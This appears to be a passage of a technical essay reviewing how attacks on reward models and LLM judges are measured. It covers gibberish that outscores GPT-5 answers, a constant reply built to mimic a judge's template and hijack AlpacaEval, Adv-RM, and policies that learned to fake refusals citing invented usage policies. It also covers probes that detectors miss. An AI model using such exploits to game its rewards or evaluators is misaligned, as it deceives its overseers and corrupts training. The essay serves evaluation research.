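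One practical obstacle is that a walk through 2,048 tokens has far more possible sequences to explore than one through 30. Another is that Wu and Hilton used gradients, which are awkward when the text is decoded and tokenized again. They mention an earlier method from computer vision, adaptive multi-level splitting, which needs only scores and raises a score threshold in stages. For instance, one could keep the top tenth of the random sequences, make small random changes to them without letting their scores fall below the current threshold, and keep the top tenth again. If reaching the reference answer's score takes 20 stages, the estimated win rate is about 10⁻²⁰.

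Like any attack, both approaches are limited to counting the winning text they find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given output is hopeless, but the output's probability is easy to work out by treating the hash as random. An estimate of zero from a walk is therefore not an upper bound on the win rate, though the 800 plain draws do give a rough one.

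The finished attack text makes it easier to estimate how rare high scores are. A researcher could insert a short stretch of it into otherwise random sequences, record how often the result outscores the reference answer, and repeat this with longer stretches. If five tokens were enough, about one random sequence in 10²² would contain them by chance. That is far too rare to find by random sampling, but it would still leave a huge number of winning texts. If nothing shorter than 1,792 tokens worked, the probability would be around 10^−9,154, and the attack would look much more like an isolated high score.

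## Beat rates against reference answers

Estimates of how rare high scores are depend on counting wins, and a win means that a text scored above the reference answer to the same prompt. The share of wins is the beat rate, which Zhang and colleagues call the attack success rate. Suppose there are N prompts with k responses each. Write yᵢ for the i-th response to prompt x, and y* for the reference answer. Then

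win(x, i) = 1 if r(x, yᵢ) > r(x, y*), otherwise 0,

B = (1 / Nk) · Σ win(x, i), with the sum over all prompts and responses.

The beat rate is useful mainly because it compares scores only within a prompt, which cancels the constant that the Bradley–Terry model leaves free for each prompt. A plain average of scores over prompts keeps these constants. On the Qwen reward model, three GPT-5 answers published as examples scored +9.44, +14.38 and +18.50, while the average over all 100 prompts was +8.12. An attack response that scores +12 would beat the first of these answers and lose to the other two.

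Subtracting the average reference score from the attack's average also removes the constants, provided that both averages cover the same prompts. But the difference still depends on the reward model's scale. Doubling every score would double every gap without changing the beat rate, so beat rates for the Llama and Qwen models are easier to compare than gaps in points. However, beat rates discard the size of each gap.

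Chatbot benchmarks call the same measure "win rate". In AlpacaEval, one of the best known, a language model judge chooses between a chatbot's answer and a reference model's answer to the same instruction. According to the benchmark's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, identical answers count as half a win each.

### Responses or prompts

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper reports a success rate of 98.0%, which the abstract describes as a share of prompts and the results table defines as a share of responses. The current version reports shares of responses throughout, with 97.6% for the Llama model and 97.9% for the Qwen model. The average scores are identical in both versions, so the researchers probably recounted the same responses. If so, the old figure was either 98 prompts out of 100 or a rounded share of responses.

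The difference is negligible here, but it can be large. A prompt-level rate needs a rule for prompts with both winning and losing responses, and the current version counts a prompt as a success if at least one of its eight responses wins. If each response independently had a 10% chance of winning, 57% of prompts would count as successes under that rule. The untrained attacker's nine wins on the Llama model are 1.125% of its responses, but they could cover from 2% to 9% of the prompts. A baseline should therefore use the same unit as the attack.

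Zhang and colleagues report that the shuffled-vocabulary attack on the Qwen model won with 743 of 800 responses and succeeded at least once on 94 of 100 prompts. All eight responses lost on each of the other six prompts, which account for 48 of the 57 failures. On the remaining 94 prompts, the attack won 743 times out of 752, or 98.8%. Saying that the attack fails 7% of the time would therefore be misleading, because the failures are concentrated in a few prompts.

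This clustering also widens the margin of error. If the 800 responses were independent, the standard error of the 92.9% beat rate would be 0.9 percentage points. Calculated from the 100 prompt-level rates, it is 2.4 or 2.5 points, depending on how the nine other failures are spread across prompts. The 800 responses therefore carry about as much information as 104 to 116 independent ones. Kish's design effect formula then gives a within-prompt correlation between 0.84 and 0.96. The estimate would improve with more prompts but hardly at all with more responses per prompt.

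The clustering probably occurs because the attack's eight scores for a prompt are close together. The lowest averaged +14.04 and the highest +15.49. Unless the reference answer's score falls inside such a narrow range, the eight responses all win or all lose. The six lost prompts may be those where GPT-5's answer scored unusually high. One of the printed answers scored +18.50, which would have beaten a typical response from this attack, though the other attack on the Qwen model beat it with +20.75.

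### Low bars and misleading averages

In the extreme case, an attack gets the same score a on every prompt, and its beat rate is the share of reference answers that score below a. This is roughly true of random text too, because its scores also vary little, so a baseline's beat rate depends on the lowest reference scores as well as on the random text.

One low reference score may explain the random tokens' eight wins on the Qwen model. A GPT-5 answer that scored around −10 would probably lose to all eight sequences for its prompt. This is a conjecture, but listing the 100 reference scores would settle it. The answer might be a refusal or a very short reply that the reward model scores low, or it might really be poor.

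If a single prompt accounts for all of the random baseline's wins, leaving it out would change the baseline from 8 wins in 800 to none in 792. The attacks' beat rates would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A few low-scoring reference answers therefore barely weaken the claim that an attack succeeds, but they can badly distort an estimate of how often unoptimised gibberish wins.

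Averages and beat rates can also rank two kinds of text in opposite orders. On the Llama model, the untrained attacker's scrambled prose had a lower average score than random tokens but beat the reference answers more often. This can happen because the average describes a typical text, while the beat rate depends on the upper tail of the scores.

Low-scoring reference answers alone do not explain the scrambled prose's nine wins well. No random sequence won on the Llama model, so every reference answer there outscored all eight random sequences for its prompt, and the winning pieces of scrambled prose must have outscored them too. The best of each prompt's eight random sequences averaged −2.33 across prompts, so the nine winners probably scored at least 15 points above the average for scrambled prose. Someone drawing thousands of samples in search of a high score would do better with scrambled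 prose than with random sequences, despite its lower average.

### Narrow and wide wins

A beat rate can't go above 100%, so it stops being informative once an attack wins nearly every time. On the Llama model, the two attacks' average scores differed by 10 points, but their beat rates were 97.6% and 100.0%. On the Qwen model, the average scores differed by only 2 points, but the beat rates differed by 5 percentage points because more of the reference scores lay close to the attacks' scores.

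Individual wins vary just as much. The table shows three of the gibberish responses that Zhang and colleagues print for the Qwen model. The last column gives the predicted chance that a person would prefer the gibberish, calculated from its lead and assuming the Bradley–Terry formula holds.

| Gibberish | GPT-5 answer | Lead | Predicted preference for the gibberish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +15.56 | +14.38 | 1.18 | 76% |
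| +20.75 | +18.50 | 2.25 | 90% |
| +21.38 | +9.44 | 11.94 | over 99.99% |

All three predictions are absurd, and each response counts as one win. But the first prediction is close to a toss-up, and a small correction to the reward model could reverse it, while the third is a far more serious error.

Saturation would also hide progress in fixing a reward model. Suppose a developer retrains the Llama model and the shuffled-vocabulary attack's average lead falls from 26 points to 5. The beat rate might still be near 100%, and a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that retraining had achieved nothing.

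The obvious remedy is to raise the bar by a margin m and report

B(m) = share of responses with r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, y*) > m

for several values of m. The ordinary beat rate is B(0). In the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 2.2 points corresponds to a predicted preference of 90%, and a lead of 4.6 points to 99%. Negative margins are useful for baselines. Random tokens on the Llama model have B(0) = 0%, but B(−10) would show how many of them came within ten points of the reference answer.

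Some benchmarks already measure how strongly a judge prefers one answer to another. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses the judge's probabilities as a continuous preference instead of a simple choice. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, the original Arena-Hard, another chatbot benchmark, used five grades to compare each answer with one fixed baseline, so that a slight win counted for less than a clear one.

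Margins again depend on the reward model's scale, so a lead of 5 points may be large on one model and small on another. One solution is to divide the lead by the typical spread of scores among good answers to the same prompt, which requires more than one good answer per prompt.

### One answer as the bar

Zhang and colleagues used a single GPT-5 answer per prompt as the reference. This is a stronger reference than judging gibberish requires, because any competent answer is better than a page of word fragments. Attacks that produce readable text are harder to judge this way, because a readable response might score higher than the reference by being a better answer.

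The weakness is that the researchers scored the reference answers only with the reward model under attack, whose judgment is in doubt. If gibberish leads by 20 points, the model could be overrating the gibberish by 20, or overrating it by 10 and underrating the good answer by 10. Underrating the good answer is also a fault, but it doesn't concern gibberish. Scoring the reference answers with other judges would help distinguish these two cases.

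Using several reference answers per prompt would show how much the beat rate depends on which answer is chosen. A researcher could collect eight answers from GPT-5 and a few from other chatbots, then compute the beat rate against the lowest-scoring, median and highest-scoring answer. If random text beats only one of the eight GPT-5 answers, that answer was easy to beat. If it beats all eight, the problem is in how the reward model handles that prompt.

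These extra answers also serve as a positive control. When two answers come independently from the same model, each is equally likely to score higher, so GPT-5's second answers should beat its first ones about half the time, which is the rate expected of equally good text. The attacks' beat rates are 93% to 100%, so the reward models score gibberish above a GPT-5 answer more consistently than they score one GPT-5 answer above another.

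Beating the highest-scoring reference answer is a stricter test, though it gets stricter as the number of reference answers grows. The published comparison doesn't include a search over readable text. A simple version would be to have GPT-5 write a thousand answers and keep the one with the highest score.

### Poor answers and long ones

Deliberately poor references would be just as useful, such as a fluent answer with the wrong facts, a good answer to a different prompt, a refusal or a one-word reply. A researcher can score these with the reward model and count how often they beat the GPT-5 answer. If good answers to a different prompt win on 10% of prompts, the reward model can't reliably score relevant answers above irrelevant ones on those prompts, and a win by gibberish there is less surprising.

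The poor answers can also serve as reference answers. Random tokens and scrambled prose lose to GPT-5's answers almost every time, so that comparison barely shows which of the two the reward model rates higher. Against refusals or one-word replies, random tokens might win 20% of the time and scrambled prose 60%. These weaker references would also show an attack's progress during training long before its text could compete with a good answer.

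Length is the most obvious mismatch in the existing comparison. One printed prompt asks for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. A good answer takes perhaps a hundred tokens, but the attack's responses can be as long as 2,048. Human and automated judges tend to favour long answers. According to the AlpacaEval documentation in Ecosyste.ms, always picking the longer answer agrees with the majority of human annotators 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for an individual annotator measured against the majority of the others.

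Length may contribute to the attack's wins, though it doesn't explain them alone, and the lengths are hard to match. A 2,048-token reference would be too long for a prompt that asks for five sentences. Shortening the attack text to a hundred tokens would remove its advantage, but training the policy under a shorter limit might have produced different text. The cleanest comparison would use prompts that call for long answers, such as requests for a detailed report, and ask GPT-5 for answers of about 2,048 tokens.

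### A constant reply that beat GPT-4

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) shows how little a high beat rate proves without controls. The researchers entered a "null model" in AlpacaEval 2.0 that gave the same reply to all 805 instructions. The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, which also supplied the reference answers. The null model's win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry on the leaderboard at the time.

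These figures are length-controlled win rates, which estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The null model's raw win rate was 76.9%. The length correction was meant to make the benchmark harder to game, but it raised that rate by almost ten points because it compensates for short replies, and the null model's reply was short. A statistical adjustment for length may therefore fail on text unlike the answers it was built for. Comparing texts of equal length avoids that risk.

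Zheng and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to write dozens of persuasive constant replies, which were not optimised by search. These contained self-praise or instructions for the judge to choose them. The four with reported win rates got between 0.0% and 0.6%. The judge therefore did not reward just any irrelevant reply, and random tokens support the same conclusion for reward models.

A different reply, also written without search, did far better, winning 76.8% of the time. The researchers wrote it by hand to imitate the layout of the judge's instructions, so that the judge would treat part of the reply as a new comparison between two empty answers. Simpler versions won 16.9% and 38.8% of the time. The researchers raised the win rate to 86.5% by adding a string of tokens found by random search, which changes one token at a time and keeps the changes that help. They ran this search on instructions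 from a separate public dataset, so the string was not fitted to the benchmark's questions.

They repeated the experiment with smaller judges, and the unsearched reply again served as the control:

| Judge | Hand-written reply | Hand-written reply plus search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.4% | 95.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.7% | 99.9% |
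| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.1% | 95.3% |

The last column alone suggests that all five judges have much the same weakness. The control shows otherwise. On GPT-4, a person guessed most of the exploit and the search added about ten points. On the other four, the hand-written reply was nearly worthless and the search did almost all the work. (It was also longer. The researchers ran 8,192 steps for the Llama judges and 384 for GPT-4.)

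Search alone was not enough on GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues adapted two earlier search methods to produce constant replies without the imitation layout, and both had win rates of 0.0%. The final reply also did not transfer to GPT-3.5 as a judge, where it won only 0.4% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the hand-written version. The search seems to have fitted the reply to peculiarities of GPT-4, making it less general.

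A good chatbot can reach the same beat rate by answering well. In the first version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% against text-davinci-003, an older and weaker model. The null model, which gives the same reply to every instruction, also had 95.3% with SOLAR as the judge. The judges, references and length adjustments differ, so the exact match is a coincidence, but we couldn't tell from the percentages alone which entrant ignored the questions. We know the null model exploited the judge because one fixed reply can't be a good answer to 805 different instructions. We can recognize gibberish by reading it, but we need some other check on quality for a fluent answer to a hard question.

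A low beat rate is also ambiguous, because a slightly damaged good answer and complete nonsense can both score about 0% against a polished reference. When Zheng and colleagues tested a defence that randomly changes responses, altering just 1.25% of the text in GPT-4o's ordinary answers reduced their win rate to nearly zero. This ambiguity is another reason to include poorer reference answers.

The experiment exploited judges that read two answers together inside a written template. The same trick wouldn't work on a reward model that scores each response separately and follows no written instructions. The benchmark is also dated. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* reports that the official leaderboard was last updated in December 2024, so it contains none of the frontier models of 2025 or 2026. The maintainers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but win rates from that judge aren't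 comparable with the published ones. According to Klu, the null model still ranks at the top of the leaderboard data.

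## Checking the score against other judges

Beat rates depend only on the scores of the reward model under attack. Scores from other sources can show whether a winning response is actually good and, if it isn't, whether other reward models share the error.

Suppose several reward models score response y to prompt x. As a simplification, write the score from model k as

rₖ(x, y) = q(x, y) + s(x, y) + eₖ(x, y) + cₖ(x).

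Here q is the response's quality, s is an error that all the models share, eₖ is an error specific to model k, and cₖ is the constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined for each prompt. Comparing the response with a reference answer removes cₖ. If the response scores higher than the reference on the attacked model, r₁, the difference may then come from q, s or e₁.

A gold judge, such as a panel of human readers, measures q. A second reward model has its own error, e₂, so a win caused by e₁ should disappear when that model scores the response. If a response wins under both models but the gold judge rates it as poor, the cause is probably s, a wrong rule both models learned. Scores on random tokens can't distinguish a win caused by e₁ from one caused by s.

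For gibberish, the second reward model is a more useful check than a gold judge, because a page of word fragments is obviously a bad answer. Zhang and colleagues attacked two reward models but don't report using either one to score the gibberish produced by attacking the other. Their four attacks produced 800 test responses each, so this test would require 3,200 more scores. The random-token baseline and GPT-5's answers already have scores from both models. Interpreting the result requires both sets of scores for comparison, since the reward models in Christian and colleagues' study differed widely even in how they scored single tokens.

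The attack that uses Qwen's vocabulary on the Llama model is a poor candidate for this test. Its text is mostly one reserved Llama token. Qwen's tokenizer would probably split that token's written name into ordinary fragments, and this alone could make the text lose its high score. The shuffled-vocabulary attack is a better candidate because its shuffle leaves the designated special tokens in place and its text contains ordinary strings such as "BrowserAnimationModule". The two targets belong to one series and may share training data, so a third model from another developer would make the test stronger.

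### An attack built on disagreement

Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, makes the second reward model part of the search. It trains a policy by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target model scores well and another model scores badly. The starting point is a measure of disagreement among K reward models that differ in their training data or random seed:

U(x, y) = standard deviation of r₁(x, y), …, r_K(x, y).

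The researchers first rescale every model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two models, U is proportional to the gap |r₁ − r₂|. The researchers reason that training data constrains the scores of familiar text, so models trained on it should agree there but can differ on unfamiliar text.

The simplest attack would maximise U while keeping r₁ above a threshold T(x), the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. But a good response could satisfy that objective if one model scored it high and the other scored it extremely high. The researchers therefore maximise

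r₁(x, y) − λ·r₂(x, y), while r₁(x, y) > T(x).

A response that misses the threshold earns r₁ minus a large constant, which pushes the policy to reach the threshold first. (The appendix gives the constant as −25, presumably a slip in sign, because subtracting a negative number would reward failure.)

The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so the second model's score, r₂, dominates the objective. With λ = 10, a response with r₁ = +1 and r₂ = −3 gets 31, while one with r₁ = +4 and r₂ = 0 gets only 4. The policy gains far more by lowering r₂ than by raising r₁, which only has to stay above average. Adv-RM's threshold is also lower than Zhang and colleagues' because the starting policy is a small Llama model rather than GPT-5.

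A filter then counts a response as a successful attack if r₁ > T(x) and U is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If U is normally distributed among ordinary responses, one in 40 of them would meet the second condition.

By this stage U is the weighted difference r₁ − λr₂. If the two models' scores on ordinary responses have a correlation of 0.8 and λ is 10, then U has a correlation of −0.998 with r₂. The filter therefore selects almost exactly the responses that the second model scores very low. A very low score is good evidence of poor quality if the second model is right, but only indirect evidence that the text is off-distribution.

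### Success when the gold judge is known

In their synthetic experiment, Bukharin and colleagues used a large reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold judge. They used it to relabel an existing preference dataset, then trained two smaller reward models on those labels. The two smaller models had the same base model and training data, and differed only in the random seed that set the data order.

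Under the standard criterion, an attack response y succeeds against an ordinary response y′ if

r₁(x, y) > r₁(x, y′) and gold(x, y) < gold(x, y′).

An attack can meet this criterion by chance when y and y′ are about equally good. If the target and the gold judge disagree on 25% of ordinary pairs, half of those disagreements favor the attacker, so an attacker who submitted another ordinary answer would succeed 12.5% of the time.

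The strict criterion requires a response to score above average with the target (a z-score above 0) and far below average with the gold judge (a z-score below −1.96), both measured against ordinary responses. The paper describes the second condition as the bottom 5% of responses, although in a normal distribution it is the bottom 2.5%.

The results on 128 test prompts were:

| Attack or control | Standard | Strict |
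| --- | --- | --- |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| Policy trained too long against the target | 7.59% | 1.34% |
| Words replaced by synonyms (Textfooler) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Answers rewritten in another style (StyleAdv) | 0% | 0% |
| Answers taken from other prompts (RRM) | 0% | 0% |

The synonym attack shows why the strict criterion matters, since its success rate falls from 18.8% to zero once the gold judge has to find the response really bad. Adv-RM also benefited from selection, because the researchers generated four attacks per prompt and kept the one with the highest U. But the synonym and style attacks failed even with 50 attempts per prompt.

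The last row is an off-distribution control, though this isn't clear from its name. RRM is a training method that adds responses from other prompts to the preference data, and according to the appendix, the "attack" pairs a prompt with such a response. These fluent answers to the wrong question never succeeded against the target on 128 prompts, so the 95% upper bound on their success rate is 2.3%. This rules out a reward model that ignores the prompt and scores only how polished the text is. It doesn't test gibberish or odd punctuation, because only the pairing is unfamiliar.

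The policy in the second row trained for 150 steps, three times the number that gave the best results. It often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Its low success rate therefore shows only that this much ordinary training seldom produced bad text, not that the target would have scored bad text correctly.

On the training prompts, Adv-RM met the strict criterion 92.91% of the time. The rate fell to 73.27% without the filter and to 16.41% with equal weights on the two models. It fell to zero without the threshold on r₁, presumably because the policy then wrote text that both models scored low.

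### When disagreement tracks quality

Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement predicts the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on attack responses. They conclude that high disagreement helps find bad responses, but that penalising disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise.

If U here means the plain gap between the two scores, the equation for rₖ suggests a simpler reading of both numbers. Subtracting r₂ from r₁ cancels both q and s, so disagreement has no particular reason to follow quality among ordinary responses. The attack responses, however, were selected for scoring well on the target. The worse such a response is, the larger the target's own error e₁ must be, and a large e₁ produces disagreement. The −0.70 may therefore come largely from the selection. Testing unselected strange text, such as shuffled sentences, would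 show whether disagreement tracks quality outside the attack.

### Faults in three large reward models

The researchers then attacked three reward models that were near the top of RewardBench at the time. Four annotators compared 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced each response. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 405B, judged pairs for 128 prompts, and the researchers counted a preference only if it was the same in both orders of the responses. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded under the standard criterion, with each judge in turn as the gold judge.

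| Target | Attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| | Synonyms | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| | Synonyms | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |
| | Synonyms | 18% | 38% | 2% |

The measured success rate depends heavily on the choice of gold judge. On the Skywork model, the same synonym attack succeeded 2% of the time according to one language model and 56% according to the other, so a success rate from a single judge means little without a control attack scored by the same judge. On the 70-billion-parameter model, people counted 83% of Adv-RM's attacks as successes, while Llama 405B counted only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues note that the attacks may fool the language-model judges too. Requiring agreement in both orders could also contribute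 to the gap, because an undecided judgment then counts as a failed attack.

Each target had a different fault. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeat the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B could give high scores to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 340B could give them to responses without punctuation.

These descriptions are short enough to test by hand. A researcher could submit each prompt as its own answer, delete the punctuation from ordinary answers, or paste random text into the middle of long ones, and compare the scores with those of the unaltered answers. If the hand-made versions scored higher on most prompts, the reward model would have a blind spot that anyone could reproduce without a search. If only the policy's versions scored higher, the description would be missing whatever the reward model responds to. Bukharin and colleagues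 illustrate the faults with examples but don't report this control.

Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to the other models, and there was no transfer between the two Nemotron models. The failures to transfer to Llama-Nemotron 70B aren't evidence that the faults are peculiar to each model, because it was the second model in the attacks on both Skywork and Nemotron-4 340B. The search had already selected text that Llama-Nemotron 70B scores low, so these attacks were guaranteed not to transfer to it. The informative results are those on models that took no part in the search, such as attacks on the 70B model tested on the 340B one. The second model in those attacks was an unnamed in-house reward model, and if it resembled the 340B model, that result would be biased too. Zhang and colleagues' attack uses scores from the target alone, so a transfer test on its text wouldn't have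 this problem.

The synthetic experiment shows more clearly what Adv-RM finds, because its two reward models had the same base and the same data. Both should therefore have learned anything the data clearly showed, and a response that one scores high and the other very low exploits an accident of a single training run. The policy produced such responses for every test prompt, including prompts it had not trained on, so an error can be an accident of training and still follow a consistent pattern across prompts. A failed transfer test therefore shows that a fault is local to one model, but doesn't show that it is random.

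*Reward Under Attack* (2026) found a similar split in process reward models, which score the steps of a solution instead of the finished answer. The researchers searched for strings of tokens that raise the scores of solutions to competition mathematics problems. On a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, 100 searched tokens raised the average reward from 0.237 to 0.954, and from 0.305 to 0.924 on another year's problems. On a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, the best result was an increase from 0.287 to only 0.352. On a Qwen model, the reward fell from 0.658 to 0.437.

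They also altered the token strings and plotted the reward around them. The rewards were low and scattered around random tokens but formed a wide, high peak around the searched tokens. Many neighbouring strings must therefore score well too, which is evidence that the high reward was not limited to a single odd string in that one small model. The same check would work on Zhang and colleagues' gibberish.

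### Errors that every judge shares

Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) states in geometric terms that averaging several judges cancels the part of the error on which they differ but leaves the part they share, which a policy can still exploit. The paper distinguishes this shared error from constants that depend only on the prompt, which shift the scores without changing which response wins.

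Adv-RM's objective does worse than overlook shared errors. Leaving out the prompt constants, it equals

r₁ − λr₂ = −(λ − 1)(q + s) + e₁ − λe₂.

With λ = 10, each point by which both models overrate a text lowers the policy's reward by nine points. The search therefore steers away from these shared faults, which are the ones that would transfer. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss responses that all the reward models wrongly score high.

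In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how much reward models have in common. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. Within each group, accuracy on familiar data had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points or less.

The reward models' scores diverged once one of them was used to select the responses. Models that shared its pretraining scored its top-ranked candidate higher than models from other pretraining runs did. On two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses first among 16 candidates more than half the time. A second judge with the same base model as the target is therefore a weak check.

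But even reward models from separate pretraining runs shared some faults. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five that appeared in every member of an ensemble and in the ensemble itself. On a dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses in the preference data, but roughly half of the policy's responses after training against the ensemble. On a summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured factual accuracy, they became shorter and dropped numbers. The researchers suggest that a policy can move so far from the training data that every model extrapolates in the same wrong direction. In that case the models agree because the text is unfamiliar, whereas Adv-RM's measure assumes that they disagree on unfamiliar text.

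They also point out that the minimum or median of several models' scores has no clear meaning, because each model has its own free constant for the prompt. Their remedy was to add a small penalty on

( r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂) )²

during training, which pulls each pair's scores toward zero. Someone testing finished reward models can't retrain them all this way, but can subtract the reference answer's score on each model before comparing them.

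A search for shared faults has to reward text that scores high on several models at once. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training a policy this way, on the combined judgment of several evaluators, though the purpose was to prevent exploitation. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first and then fell while the evaluators' reward kept rising. To search for gibberish, a researcher could reward each output by its smallest lead over the reference answer across, say, three reward models from different developers. Gibberish that beat the reference answer on all three would be direct evidence of a shared fault.

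### When the gold judge is wrong too

The gold judge can also share an error, so a bad response passes as a good one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It labelled data for training smaller judges based on Qwen3, which then supplied the reward for training policies.

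Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Policies trained against them earned rising rewards while the gold judge's score fell, which revealed the exploitation. Other small judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Policies trained against these also earned high scores from the gold judge, which would normally be evidence that their answers were good.

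Reading the answers showed that the policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. The trick worked even though the researchers had added a rule to the judge's instructions to guard against manipulative answers. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training and is the usual judge for the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. On that benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

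This is a wrong rule in the strict sense, since it works across prompts and on more than one judge. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, though, so the result doesn't show that judges from other developers share the error. Both judges approved the refusals, and only reading the text revealed the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a milder version of the same effect: their large evaluator, trained on the same preference data as the reward models, detected less exploitation than a general language model that had never seen that data. A gold judge should therefore share neither training data nor a base model with the target, and people should read at least a sample of the winning responses.

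### Evidence from internal activations

A reward model's score compresses a long list of internal activations into one number, and those activations may distinguish responses that the score does not. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a standard measure of how unusual a point is, the Mahalanobis distance. If h is the list of activations for a response, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance for ordinary responses, then

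distance = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ).

The covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary responses vary little. Across 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 had identified as exploiting the reward model were outliers by this measure. A high score doesn't make a response count as familiar under this measure, as it does with the energy detector that LeVine and colleagues tried.

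*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) examined only high-scoring responses, where genuine and exploitative answers overlapped. The two groups separated clearly along one direction in the activations, but the samples were unbalanced. The high-scoring group for the exploitation of code tests contained 303 exploitative responses and 2 genuine ones, so it gives little evidence of how often the detector would flag good code.

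*U-Space* (2026) uses pairs of responses to the same task, one that games the stated scoring rule and one that does the task. It derives a direction from chat models' activations on 70 pairs, and this direction also separates new pairs, including some with unfamiliar ways of cheating. The paper also measures how well response length alone separates the pairs, which is the kind of matched control a detector needs.

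These tests used readable exploits, and a detector that works on them may not help with gibberish. Random tokens would probably be outliers too, so a detector that flags both them and attack text would only confirm that both are unfamiliar. A similar problem appears in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), where a measure of unfamiliarity flagged a wrong mathematical answer that the reward model had placed in the 99.8th percentile. According to the paper, this was probably because the answer ignored the required format, so a correct answer with the same formatting error might have been flagged too.

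A more informative experiment would compare the activations for GPT-5's answers, random tokens, scrambled prose and attack text, all of similar length. If the attack text lay near GPT-5's answers and the other gibberish lay far away, the search would have found text that the network represents much like a good answer. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) has already applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations into more interpretable features, to the Llama model that Zhang and colleagues attacked. It tested rewritten answers and answers with added phrases such as "This response is helpful and safe", but the same tool could process gibberish.

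A detector is also a neural network, so it can also misjudge strange text. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a probe that estimates how likely it is that a record of an AI agent's actions contains reward exploitation. Replacing one token in a short artificial sequence moved the estimate from 0.003 to 0.877. In image classification, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis detection caught every case of an attack designed without the detector in mind. When the attack took the detector into account, the detection rate fell to zero, even for a separate detector fitted to different data. An activation measure is therefore more useful for examining text from a search that never used it, such as Zhang and colleagues' attack, than for guarding a reward model during training.

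For simple nonsense, the probability that a language model assigns to the text can serve as a judge that needs less compute. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, this probability perfectly separated real replies from word-shuffled ones, but a later screen that combined it with the surprise test also rejected some witty replies. This probability might fail to identify highly repetitive gibberish, because a fragment becomes easy to predict after a few repetitions.

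### Retraining as a test

A developer can also examine a fault by trying to train it away. The developer adds training pairs in which a good answer beats generic junk, such as random tokens or repeated fragments, and retrains the reward model. If the old attack text loses its high score and a new attack fails, the fault was probably part of a general weakness on strange text. If the old attack text still scores high, the fault is more specific than a weakness on generic junk.

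The test needs a control because retraining changes the model even when the data stays the same. In Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic experiment, a second model trained on the same data in a different order gave the attack text very low scores. If junk had been added to the second model's training data, it would have seemed to fix a fault that retraining alone removed. The developer should therefore train one copy with junk and another without it, then run a new attack on both. The attack must be new because Goodfellow and colleagues' noise-trained image network still failed on slightly adjusted noise.

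Bukharin and colleagues retrained with attack text instead of junk. They paired about 1,000 attack responses with ordinary responses that scored above average on the target model, marked the ordinary ones as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the Adv-RM attack no longer succeeded.

The result suggests that this search can reach only a few kinds of fault. If each reward model had an endless supply of unrelated high scores, a new search should have kept finding more. However, the search looks only for text on which two models disagree, so it would miss errors they share, however many rounds were run. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the policies worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in the attack text.

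Policies trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones. The repair barely changed the reward model's overall RewardBench accuracy, which rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The two rounds tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 hours on A100 chips.

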